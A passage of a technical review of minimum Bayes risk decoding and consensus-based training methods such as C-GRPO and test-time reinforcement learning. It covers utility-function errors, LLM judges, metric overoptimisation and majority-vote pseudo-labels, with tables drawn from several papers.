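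The shared error b(y) doesn't average out, and selection makes it worse. Suppose all the candidates have the same true consensus score and both kinds of error are normally distributed. The table shows how much each kind of error, acting alone, inflates the winner's score on average:

| Error in the utility | G = 4 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each pair, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
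| Shared by all of an output's comparisons, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Drawing more samples reduces the harm from pair errors but gives MBR decoding more chances to find an output that the utility function overrates. In the translation example, a shared error of 0.1 in favour of B would put B ahead of A at any G.

### The metric improves more than the output

Because MBR decoding maximises its utility function, scores on that function overstate how much the output improves. Jinnai cites findings of this kind by Freitag and colleagues and by Kovács and colleagues, and therefore didn't use word error rate as the utility in speech recognition. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript.

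One of Jinnai's comparisons shows the effect on a small scale. Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, produced 64 transcripts for each recording, and three utility functions chose among them. SentBERT compares texts by their embeddings, and SemDist measures the distance between those same embeddings. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Word error rate | MetricX | SemDist |
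|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 0.042 | 1.750 | 0.060 |
| MBR with BLEU (word overlap) | 0.033 | 1.650 | 0.053 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 0.035 | 1.650 | 0.056 |
| MBR with SentBERT | 0.034 | 1.675 | 0.050 |

SentBERT gives the best SemDist but does slightly worse than BLEU on the other two measures, so a developer who looked only at SemDist would overestimate how good SentBERT is as a utility. Most of the gain is real, though, because all three utilities improve on ordinary decoding by every measure.

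### When the average answer is a poor answer

Even an accurate utility function can lead to a bad choice if good answers come in several distinct forms. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either a list of steps to fix it or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR decoding with BLEURT returned a response that mixed the two.

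Some made-up utilities show how this happens. Suppose the samples are two lists of steps, three emails and one mixture of the two forms. The utility is 0.6 between two responses in the same form, 0.1 between a list and an email, 0.45 between the mixture and any other response, and 1 between a response and itself. The mixture has the highest consensus score, 0.54, against 0.48 for each email and 0.39 for each list. It wins because it is moderately similar to every other response, even though nobody would consider it a good answer.

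To see how common such failures are, Eikema and colleagues had a language model with 13 billion parameters write 25 responses in each of several forms for each of 3,000 prompts. The forms were types of dialogue move, emotions, or layouts such as a list or a table. They then checked whether MBR decoding's choice from all the responses matched its choice from only the responses of the same form. The two choices matched in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. A random choice would match 4% of the time.

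They propose three changes to the utility:

- A cut-off replaces every utility below a threshold with zero or a small constant. In the router example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves each email with 0.37, each list with 0.27 and the mixture with 0.17, so an email wins.
- Clustering sorts the outputs by form and applies MBR decoding only within the largest cluster.
- Structure embeddings multiply each utility by how similar the two outputs are in form.

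Clustering and structure embeddings raised the success rate on this test by 28 to 39 percentage points, and the cut-off raised it by 6 to 12. Their effect on quality was less consistent. The next table gives win rates on two sets of instructions, against the older model text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and against GPT-4o on MT-Bench. BERTScore was the utility, and a language model was the judge.

| Test | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
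|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The only large gain was 11 of 80 prompts, on the first turn of MT-Bench. It came from the cut-off, which had helped least with choosing the best output of a given form. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether gains were larger on prompts whose responses varied more in form, and found no clear trend. Compromise answers are a real problem, but it isn't clear that fixing them explains the improvement.

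### Judges that compare two answers

Similarity measures such as BERTScore don't take the prompt into account, while a language model used as a judge can read the prompt and both answers. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used such judges as utility functions in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. Their main judge, Prometheus-2-7B, scores an answer from 1 to 5. It can do this with or without a second answer for comparison, so they could use it for both MBR decoding and best-of-N.

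They tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and drew 30 outputs per prompt. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of wins against GPT-4's answers, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10. GPT-4o judged both. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step:

| How the output was chosen | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench |
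|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with SFR-Embedder | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest output | −3.5 | −0.04 |

MBR decoding with Prometheus did best on both tests. ROUGE did almost as well as best-of-N with a trained judge, even though it measures only word overlap and has no information about the task. SFR-Embedder, which compares embeddings, tended to select longer outputs. This looks like a shared error of the b(y) kind, and it would explain why the embedder did worse on the length-adjusted test.

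The advantage over best-of-N held for all six judges that Wu and colleagues tried. These are the average gains on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7b | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33b | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-70b-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Judges may be more accurate when they have a second answer to compare with, as earlier studies found when people wrote the second answer. Averaging may also cancel some of the judge's individual mistakes. In their experiments, the second answer was only another sample, although the instructions to the Llama judges described it as the best possible answer from a human expert.

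MBR decoding also uses far more computation in this comparison, with 900 judgements per prompt against 30 for best-of-N. Because each score is a whole number from 1 to 5, many of the 30 outputs must tie under best-of-N, while MBR decoding's average of 30 scores separates them. A fairer control would score each output 30 times without a second answer and average the results.

In best-of-N, a trained reward model did better than the judges. Starling-RM-7B gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than MBR decoding with Prometheus-2-7B, and needed only one score per output. MBR decoding with the larger judges, Llama-3-70b-Instruct and Prometheus-2-8x7B, gained more than Starling. These results favour consensus over judges that score one answer at a time, but not over a good reward model of similar size to the judge.

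Wu and colleagues also compared MBR decoding with a consensus method that uses less compute, in which the policy takes all 30 outputs as input and selects the most consistent one. On two Llama 3.1 models, this method raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.4 points, compared with 4.9 points for MBR decoding with Prometheus.

Most of this evidence depends on GPT-4o's judgement. In a small human study of 60 prompts, volunteers preferred the MBR output on 18 and the greedy output on 10, and rated the rest equal. Chance could easily produce such a split. The gains were larger on writing tasks than on reasoning, perhaps because few of the samples for a hard problem may be correct. Wu and colleagues expect weak judges to stop being useful for very strong policies and complex tasks, and the policies they tested are far weaker than the best models of 2026. They went on to train policies on the selected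 outputs.

### Which comparisons should count most

The standard consensus score gives every comparison equal weight. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) question this in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* because many utility functions give a different score when the two texts are swapped. For example, if a utility measures how much of one text appears in another, a short text contained in a longer one gets a full score, but the longer text scores lower against the short one.

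They split each utility into four factors with adjustable weights: one for each direction of comparison, one for how well the candidate agrees with the group overall, and one for how well the pseudo-reference does. In the four-translation table, A's column holds 29% of the total utility and D's holds 18%, so D counts 0.61 times as much as A as a pseudo-reference under standard MBR decoding. Doubling the weight of the pseudo-reference's agreement factor squares this ratio to 0.37, which gives an unusual output even less influence on which candidate wins.

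In translation tests with 256 samples per sentence, BLEU and BERTScore improved steadily as this weight increased, while COMET and chrF gave mixed results. Across translation, summarisation and image captioning, the best weights depended more on the utility function than on the task, so weights chosen on one task may carry over to another.

The evidence that direction matters is weaker. Giving the reverse comparison more weight usually lowered BLEU, chrF and COMET. It raised BERTScore, but BERTScore gives the same result in both directions, so the gain must come from how the method rescales the utilities. Sakai and colleagues also evaluated outputs with the same metric that selected them, which tends to inflate the results. When they applied the best weights from one year's English-to-German test to the next year's, chrF rose only from 50.05 to 50.18.

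### Where consensus works in speech recognition, and where it fails

Speech recognition should suit MBR decoding, since correct transcripts of the same recording closely resemble each other. Jinnai found that it usually does. On clear English recordings from LibriSpeech, MBR decoding with 4 samples cut Whisper-large-v3's word error rate from 0.036 to 0.031, and 64 samples cut it to 0.029. The error rate also fell in all seven other languages tested. For two models outside the Whisper family, 8 samples were not enough to beat the best beam search.

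Choosing by agreement still helped on LibriSpeech with background noise, lowering the error rate from 0.081 to 0.057. But on AMI-IHM, a collection of recorded meetings, it raised the error rate from 0.380 to 0.568, with the increase concentrated in utterances of fewer than six words. Many of the utterances in AMI-IHM are only a word or two long, such as "yeah" or "hmm". BLEU treats "yeah" and "yes" as entirely different, so it often gives the candidates nearly the same score and the choice is close to arbitrary.

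Consensus also needs samples that differ. Jinnai tried Wav2Vec 2.0, a different type of model, and found its predictions so concentrated that random sampling gave the same transcript every time. Raising the temperature enough to produce variety ruined the transcripts.

On LibriSpeech, Jinnai compared MBR decoding with two methods that score one transcript at a time. A model trained to rank transcripts without using the audio had an error rate of 0.073, and a combination of language-model and recogniser scores had 0.043. Greedy decoding had an error rate of 0.042 and MBR decoding 0.033. Always picking the best of the 64 samples would have given 0.013, so MBR decoding achieved about a third of the possible improvement over greedy decoding. On Japanese recordings with background noise, it achieved about a tenth.

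Within a single prompt, consensus correlated moderately with quality in speech recognition and weakly in open-ended tasks. Across the 64 transcripts of a recording, the consensus score's correlation with the word error rate averaged −0.39, where a perfect score would approach −1. Wu and colleagues compared consensus scores with GPT-4o's ratings of 30 answers to the same instruction and found an average rank correlation between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the judge. The two results are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of quality.

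## Training a model on agreement among its samples

MBR decoding with 32 samples takes 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons for every prompt. As with best-of-N, a developer can do this work once, on a set of training prompts, and train the policy on the results.

### Copying the winner

The simplest method fine-tunes the policy on the outputs that MBR decoding selects. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, tried it on an English-to-German translation model with 375 million parameters. They drew 256 translations of each sentence and used BLEURT to compare them with one another, which took 7.65 minutes per sentence on one of Google's TPU chips. Scoring the 200,000 sentences of their larger training set therefore took about 25,500 chip-hours.

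These are COMET scores on a 2022 test set, using beam search except in the second row:

| Training data | COMET |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.8 |
| None, with MBR decoding | 59.4 |
| Its own beam search outputs, 30,000 sentences | 57.1 |
| Its own MBR outputs, 30,000 sentences | 58.0 |
| Its own MBR outputs, 200,000 sentences | 59.9 |
| Human translations, 30,000 sentences | 61.0 |
| PaLM-2's MBR outputs, 200,000 sentences | 63.5 |

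Training the model on its own beam search outputs made it slightly worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. When the model was its own teacher, the only new supervision came from BLEURT. The best result came from a stronger teacher, Google's PaLM-2, which Finkelstein and colleagues had first fine-tuned on human translations, so gold references still contributed indirectly to that result.

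This version of COMET was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT, so it is not an independent check here. The model trained on 30,000 of its own MBR outputs did slightly worse than the base model on another metric, MetricX-23. Applying MBR decoding to that model also lowered its COMET score from 58.0 to 55.2, which Finkelstein and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the utility function. Professional translators evaluated five of the systems in the study, but none of the five was trained on MBR outputs.

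### Learning from the rest of the ranking

Training a model only on the sample with the highest consensus score ignores the scores of the other samples. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, also trained on lower-ranked samples. They drew 8 to 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, and ranked them by consensus score, computed with BLEURT. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the top-ranked translation to the middle one, and the middle one to the bottom-ranked one. Apart from two example translations in the prompt, training used no human translations.

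On a Chinese-to-English test, the trained model scored 63.9 on BLEURT and 78.7 on COMET with ordinary beam search. The base model scored 60.3 and 77.0 with beam search, and 63.4 and 78.3 with MBR decoding over 32 samples. When training instead paired each of 32 translations with the next in the ranking, BLEURT reached only 60.4, perhaps because neighbouring scores differ by little more than error.

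The method also needed a fairly strong pull toward the base policy, which means a fairly large β. The next table shows what happened on the same test as Yang and colleagues varied β, with 8 samples per sentence and a different choice of pairs:

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
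| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

At β = 0.1, the outputs became repetitive. BLEURT rose by more than 4 points, while the other two metrics fell well below the base model's scores. BLEURT therefore overrated the repetitive text, even though it was comparing each output with a human translation.

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to following instructions, with the Prometheus judge as the utility function. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 base models on 3,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. Three rounds of DPO followed, each with 3,000 new prompts and 12 outputs per prompt, and the outputs with the highest and lowest consensus scores formed a pair. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with pairs that the same judge chose by scoring one output at a time. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

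| Model and decoding | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, greedy decoding | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Before DPO, MBR decoding | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| After DPO on best-of-N pairs, greedy decoding | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| After DPO on MBR pairs, greedy decoding | 8.9% | 15.3% |

After training, the larger model did better with a single output than it had with MBR decoding, and the smaller one achieved most of the gain from MBR decoding. Three rounds of training the 7B model to copy only the winning outputs brought it to just 6.5%, so the contrast with bad outputs seems to matter here. The supervision came from Prometheus, whose training used evaluations by stronger models, and from GPT-3.5's conversations.

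### One step of Consensus-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues replace the fixed ranking with fresh samples from the current policy. In their method, Consensus-GRPO or C-GRPO, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group of G outputs for a prompt, with G = 32 for translation and 16 for summarisation.
2. Score each output by its average BLEURT against the whole group, including itself.
3. Subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation to get the advantages.
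4. Update the policy as in ordinary GRPO, without a KL penalty.

They also test a version called C-Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation and a division by output length.

In the earlier four-translation table, the consensus scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.105, which gives these advantages:

| Output | Consensus score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
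| A, mistranslation | 0.70 | +0.96 |
| B, mistranslation | 0.65 | +0.48 |
| C, mistranslation | 0.625 | +0.24 |
| D, あと3分 | 0.425 | −1.67 |

The update makes all three mistranslations more probable and the correct translation less probable. MBR decoding would have made the same mistake once, but training builds it into the policy. The utilities in that table are invented, but the trained model did produce the mistranslation for "3 minutes to go...". The paper doesn't give the base model's translation, so it isn't clear whether training caused the error or left it in place.

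Ichihara and colleagues contrast C-GRPO with earlier methods, which they say typically relied on gold references, teacher labels or preference data. That is true of the runs with PaLM-2 as teacher, but Finkelstein and colleagues' self-taught models and Yang and colleagues' method used almost nothing beyond source texts and BLEURT. C-GRPO's clearer advance is that it learns from every sample and keeps drawing new ones as the policy changes.

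### How well it translates

The translation experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to translate English texts from the WMT campaigns of 2021 to 2023 into Japanese, Chinese and German. The next table shows COMET scores on the 2024 test sets, averaged over the six combinations of model and target language. The last figure in the table is an average of the six separate results in the paper.

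| Method | Average COMET |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.616 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding | 0.711 |
| GRPO with self-rewarding | 0.714 |
| C-GRPO | 0.719 |
| C-Dr. GRPO | 0.748 |
| GRPO with gold references | 0.787 |

GRPO with gold references used BLEURT against a human translation as its reward, so its gain over the base model shows how much those translations help. C-GRPO achieved 60% of that gain and C-Dr. GRPO 77% without seeing a human translation. Random rewards, which contain no information about quality, produced a small average gain that came entirely from the two Chinese settings.

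The averages hide large differences between settings:

| Model and target language | MBR decoding | C-GRPO | C-Dr. GRPO | Fine-tuning on MBR outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 0.713 | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.754 |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.778 |
| Llama, German | 0.768 | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| Mistral, Japanese | 0.632 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.555 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 0.672 | 0.708 | 0.759 | 0.563 |
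| Mistral, German | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.728 | 0.613 |

C-GRPO performed worse than MBR decoding in three of the six settings, and C-Dr. GRPO did in two. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that C-GRPO is sensitive to poor pseudo-references and to normalisation within the group. When the samples largely agree, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in consensus into full-sized updates. C-Dr. GRPO omits this division, but it also treats length differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

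Copying the MBR outputs worked best for Llama, with an average of 0.766 against 0.754 for C-Dr. GRPO, although the paper's text describes C-Dr. GRPO as having the best average among methods without references. Copying made Mistral worse than it was before training. The translation scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

A trained policy can beat MBR decoding because training changes what the policy samples, whereas MBR decoding only chooses among the base policy's samples. On 32 English-to-Japanese examples, Ichihara and colleagues found that the average quality of Llama's samples rose during training while their spread fell, mostly in the first 4,000 of about 8,200 steps.

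### The comparison with self-rewarding

In the self-rewarding runs, the policy's base model also served as the judge. These runs almost matched C-GRPO with the best judging prompt, but a prompt taken from earlier work on judges lowered their average across the six settings from 0.714 to 0.456, far below the base model's score. BLEURT has the practical advantage of needing no judging prompt.

The size of that drop is hard to interpret. The first prompt asked for a number from 0 to 1, while the second asked for written feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. Ichihara and colleagues say their code takes the first number in the judge's reply and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. They don't say whether they handled the second format differently. If they used the same code for both, every score from 1 to 5 would have become 1, and a number in the feedback could have been read as the score.

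The comparison also changes two things at once. Self-rewarding scores each output alone with an untrained judge, whereas C-GRPO compares outputs with one another using BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. Ichihara and colleagues ruled out a stronger judge because it would add a signal from outside the base model, but BLEURT adds one too. Using the policy's own judgements as the utility in C-GRPO would separate the effect of consensus from the effect of BLEURT.

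### Summaries, biased questions and small models

XSum is a set of news articles with one-sentence human summaries, and ROUGE-Lsum measures word overlap with those summaries. C-GRPO raised Llama's ROUGE-Lsum on XSum from 0.362 to 0.410, while MBR decoding barely changed it, at 0.365, and self-rewarding lowered it to 0.254. C-GRPO beat MBR decoding on 384 of the 500 test articles. For Mistral, C-GRPO and MBR decoding both raised the score from 0.231 to 0.247, and C-Dr. GRPO barely improved it.

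JBBQ is a set of Japanese questions about people in groups that often face stereotypes. Many of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". Accuracy on 500 test questions was:

| Model | Base | Self-rewarding | MBR decoding | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.8% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama | 42.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

For Llama, the lead over MBR decoding is five questions. Ichihara and colleagues argue that consensus is a more stable signal than the judgement of a model that may share the policy's biases. But agreement among the policy's own samples can reflect the same biases. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model judges better or just answers "unknown" more often.

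C-GRPO improved most of the other models tested on XSum, but it clearly harmed the two smallest Qwen2 models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A weak model may produce too few good summaries for agreement to favour them. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the paper reports no such decline for Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes.

On one A100 GPU, C-GRPO training and evaluation took about 5 hours on XSum, and MBR decoding took about 2 hours per 500 articles. From this, Ichihara and colleagues estimate that training saves time overall after roughly 1,300 articles. This estimate is probably too low. One pass over the 5,000 training articles includes sampling a group for each article and comparing its members, which would take 20 hours at the stated speed of MBR decoding. The MBR code was therefore either much less efficient or used larger groups. With equal efficiency and equal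 group sizes, training on 5,000 articles would take at least as long as MBR decoding on 5,000 articles, so training would not save time until at least 5,000 articles had been processed.

### What the gradient theorem covers

Ichihara and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for C-GRPO. The quantity they want to maximise is the average consensus score of the policy's outputs. If the pseudo-references also come from the policy π, this is the average utility between two independent outputs for the same prompt:

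J(π) = E[ u(y, y′) ], with y and y′ both drawn from π

Their theorem states that the average update is α·∇J, where ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest and α is a positive number. If so, each small step raises agreement on average. The theorem rests on several simplifications:

- Each output has its exact expected utility, not an estimate from a group.
- The policy chooses a whole output at once, and all outputs have the same length.
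- The objective changes smoothly with the policy's weights, and the updates have limited variance.
- The policy that generates the samples can produce anything the updated policy can.
- The group's standard deviation is unrelated to the direction of the update. The version for C-Dr. GRPO doesn't need this assumption.

The proof also treats each output's consensus score as a fixed reward. In training, the score isn't fixed, because changing the policy also changes the pseudo-references. Whether this matters depends on the utility function, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Let a(y) be the average utility of y when it is the candidate, and c(y) the average utility of the policy's outputs when y is the text they are compared with. Differentiating J gives

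∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · [ a(y) + c(y) ]

while the update in the proof follows only Σ ∇π(y) · a(y).

If the utility is symmetric, so that u(y, y′) = u(y′, y), then a(y) = c(y). The true gradient is then twice the one in the proof, so the theorem still holds with α halved.

With an asymmetric utility, the update can lower agreement instead of raising it. Suppose a policy gives a short summary 20% of the time and a long one that contains it 80% of the time, and the utility measures how much of the candidate appears in the other text. The short summary scores 1 against both. The long one scores 1 against itself and 0.5 against the short one. The consensus scores are then 1.0 for the short summary and 0.9 for the long one, so the update makes the short summary more likely. As it does, agreement J falls from 0.92 to 0.875, which it reaches when the policy gives each summary half the time. J rises again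 only once the short summary is the more common one.

Averaging u(y, y′) and u(y′, y) makes the utility symmetric without changing J, and requires no extra comparisons because the method already compares every pair in both directions. BLEURT may need this because Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) define it as a function of a reference and a candidate, in that order, and nothing in its design makes the two interchangeable. Ichihara and colleagues don't report how much BLEURT's scores change when the texts are swapped.

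If the theorem is instead read as keeping the pseudo-references frozen, it is correct for a single update, which raises agreement with the frozen policy's outputs. But the proof of a second theorem, on convergence, adds up progress on one objective over T updates to show that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. That argument fails if the objective changes with every update. Even where it holds, it shows only that the policy approaches a point where the objective's gradient is zero, which may not be its maximum.

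Estimating consensus from the group causes a smaller problem. The theorem allows groups of two, but if the utility is symmetric and gives every text 1 against itself, the two outputs always have the same consensus score, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. For C-Dr. GRPO with such a utility and group size G, the average update is (G − 1)(G − 2)/G² times the update with frozen pseudo-references. This factor is 0.91 at G = 32 and 0.38 at G = 4, so estimation weakens the update without changing its average direction.

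### Any fixed answer maximises agreement

Reaching the maximum of J would not guarantee a good policy. The argument takes one line and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the utility never exceeds 1 and every text scores 1 against itself. If the policy always produces one text z, then

J = u(z, z) = 1

which is the highest possible value. This holds whatever z is. A policy that always gives the correct translation reaches the maximum, but so does one that always gives the mistranslation, or one that answers every prompt with the same irrelevant sentence. The source text appears nowhere in J unless the utility function reads it, and BLEURT does not.

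Quality therefore has to come from the distribution that training starts with. In the four-translation example, suppose the policy starts by producing each output a quarter of the time and can adjust each probability separately. A has the highest consensus score at the start and after every exact update, so the policy ends up producing A every time, and J rises from 0.60 to 1. If the policy instead starts by producing D, the correct translation, 60% of the time, with the rest split evenly, then D keeps the highest score and the policy ends up producing it every time, even though the prompt and the utility function are the same.

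Other factors limit how far this goes in practice. The reported runs used a small learning rate and no more than two passes through the data. The policy also shares its weights across prompts, so it can't choose an arbitrary answer for each prompt independently. If the utility gives paraphrases nearly the maximum score, the policy gains little by converging on one exact wording. None of these factors makes a good answer score higher than a bad one that the samples favour equally.

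Because the objective rewards concentration, successful training should reduce the spread in the translation experiments whether or not the outputs improve. The evidence of improvement is that the average COMET score against human translations rose as the spread fell.

Finkelstein and colleagues' results fit this account. Quality estimation worked at least as well as consensus when the small model was its own teacher, but consensus worked better when PaLM-2 was the teacher. They suggest that the small model's samples were too unlike human translations to serve as references, while PaLM-2's were close enough.

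### How far BLEURT is a reward model

C-GRPO trains no reward model, but BLEURT's developers had already trained something very similar. Sellam and colleagues started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and first trained it on about 6.5 million altered sentences from Wikipedia, using signals such as word overlap and entailment. They then collected examples of a reference x, a candidate x̃ and a human rating, and trained the model to minimise

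loss = average of ( human rating − f(x, x̃) )²

BLEURT's training ratings came from the WMT campaigns, with 5,360 examples for the 2017 test and 147,691 for 2019. Reward models usually learn from choices between two outputs rather than from ratings, and they read the prompt rather than a reference. But like BLEURT, they are neural networks that predict human judgement, and both can fail on texts unlike their training data. Sellam and colleagues warn that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may not distinguish the best systems of 2019. C-GRPO also uses BLEURT to compare one machine output with another, although BLEURT learned from ratings of candidates against references. Summaries and answers to questions about social bias differ even more from the rated translations.

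BLEURT can also be overoptimised. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation models to maximise various metrics against human references. This table shows the percentage change in three scores for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Metric used in training | That metric | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
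| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | +13.4 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100 | −435 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100 | −574 |

The model trained on BLEURT learned to output a garbled German hotel review for unrelated sentences. Its two most common outputs were nearly identical and together accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT scored one of these reviews between 0.83 and 0.90 against references such as "123" and "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues traced the text to hotel reviews in the translation training data.

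Consensus would not protect against such an output. Suppose 31 ordinary translations score 0.75 against one another, and a hotel review scores 0.85 against each of them. The review's consensus score is about 0.85, while no ordinary translation can exceed 0.77. MBR decoding would return the review, and C-GRPO would give it an advantage of 5.6 if the other 31 consensus scores are equal. The review is an extreme case of the shared error b(y) from the previous section, since every comparison overrates it.

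Ichihara and colleagues used the same version, BLEURT-20, and also translated into German, yet COMET rose in their experiments. Their policies may never have sampled such a text, or may have stayed close enough to the base policy to avoid it. Yan and colleagues trained different models with a different algorithm, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a higher BLEURT score is weak evidence of quality after training on BLEURT. Even in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, training Mistral on XSum with gold references raised BLEURT from 0.641 to 0.726 while ROUGE fell from 0.230 to 0.167.

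A utility function not trained on human ratings would make the method more clearly independent of a reward model, but not necessarily safer. BERTScore and BARTScore are two such metrics. The model trained on BERTScore stayed stable but improved little. BARTScore, which scores a text by its probability under a language model, failed worse than BLEURT. In the German-to-English experiment, it rewarded long repetitions of the word "Mallorca!".

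Consensus still uses BLEURT differently from how an ordinary reward model is used. It averages many comparisons, which reduces errors specific to a pair, and it allows an existing metric to score outputs for prompts that have no reference. Finkelstein and colleagues also trained the small model on translations selected by a quality-estimation metric, which allows a rough test of what consensus adds. That metric also learned from human ratings, but it scores each translation once against its source. With 30,000 sentences, training on the translations selected by quality estimation raised COMET by 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 for consensus. With 200,000 sentences, the gains were 2.7 and 2.2 points. COMET and BLEURT were trained on the same ratings, so the COMET scores should, if anything, have been biased towards consensus.

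## Majority vote as a reward, and why it can collapse

C-GRPO needs BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, to measure how similar two translations are. A mathematics problem usually has a short final answer, so majority voting can measure agreement without such a metric.

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used this kind of agreement as a training reward in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The policy trains on the test questions without seeing their answers.

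### Training on the most common answer

One step of TTRL goes as follows:

1. Draw a group of outputs for a problem and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the correct one. This is the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to outputs that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the policy, usually with GRPO, and repeat with fresh samples.

Suppose five of eight outputs end in the answer 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The five outputs with 12 each get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29, whether or not 12 is right.

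Early results were encouraging, and later groups have reproduced large gains. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on four sets of mathematics problems, using 64 outputs per problem for the vote and 32 of those for the update. Average accuracy rose from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B.

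The last gain probably overstates what the model learned. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B started at 52.9% accuracy on MATH-500, but in discussing that benchmark they also say the model reliably solved 74.4% of the problems from the start. The starting score may therefore have been low for a reason other than ability, such as answers in the wrong format.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results in a broader test, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five models on each of six benchmarks and reported accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget rather than peak accuracy. With TTRL, accuracy ended above its starting value in 23 of the 30 combinations and below it in four. The other three runs collapsed before the end. The largest fall among the completed runs was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct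 on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro.

### What more votes can fix

A vote can be wrong in two ways. The answer that the policy gives most often may itself be wrong, which Wang and colleagues call population-majority bias. Or that answer may be right, but a different one wins by chance in a finite sample. For a problem with two possible answers, they combine these into one formula:

probability that the vote is wrong = B + (1 − 2B) · V

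B is 1 if the policy's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the sampled vote differs from that answer. The vote is therefore wrong with probability V when B = 0 and 1 − V when B = 1.

As in majority voting without training, more votes make V smaller, which helps only when B = 0. The binomial distribution gives these probabilities that the vote is wrong:

| The policy is right | 31 votes | 101 votes |
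|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 13% | 2% |
| 40% of the time | 87% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues prove that V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of votes and ρ is the probability that the policy is right. At ρ = 0.6 this bound gives 54% and 13%, far above the true values of V. It still shows that chance errors become exponentially rarer as m grows.

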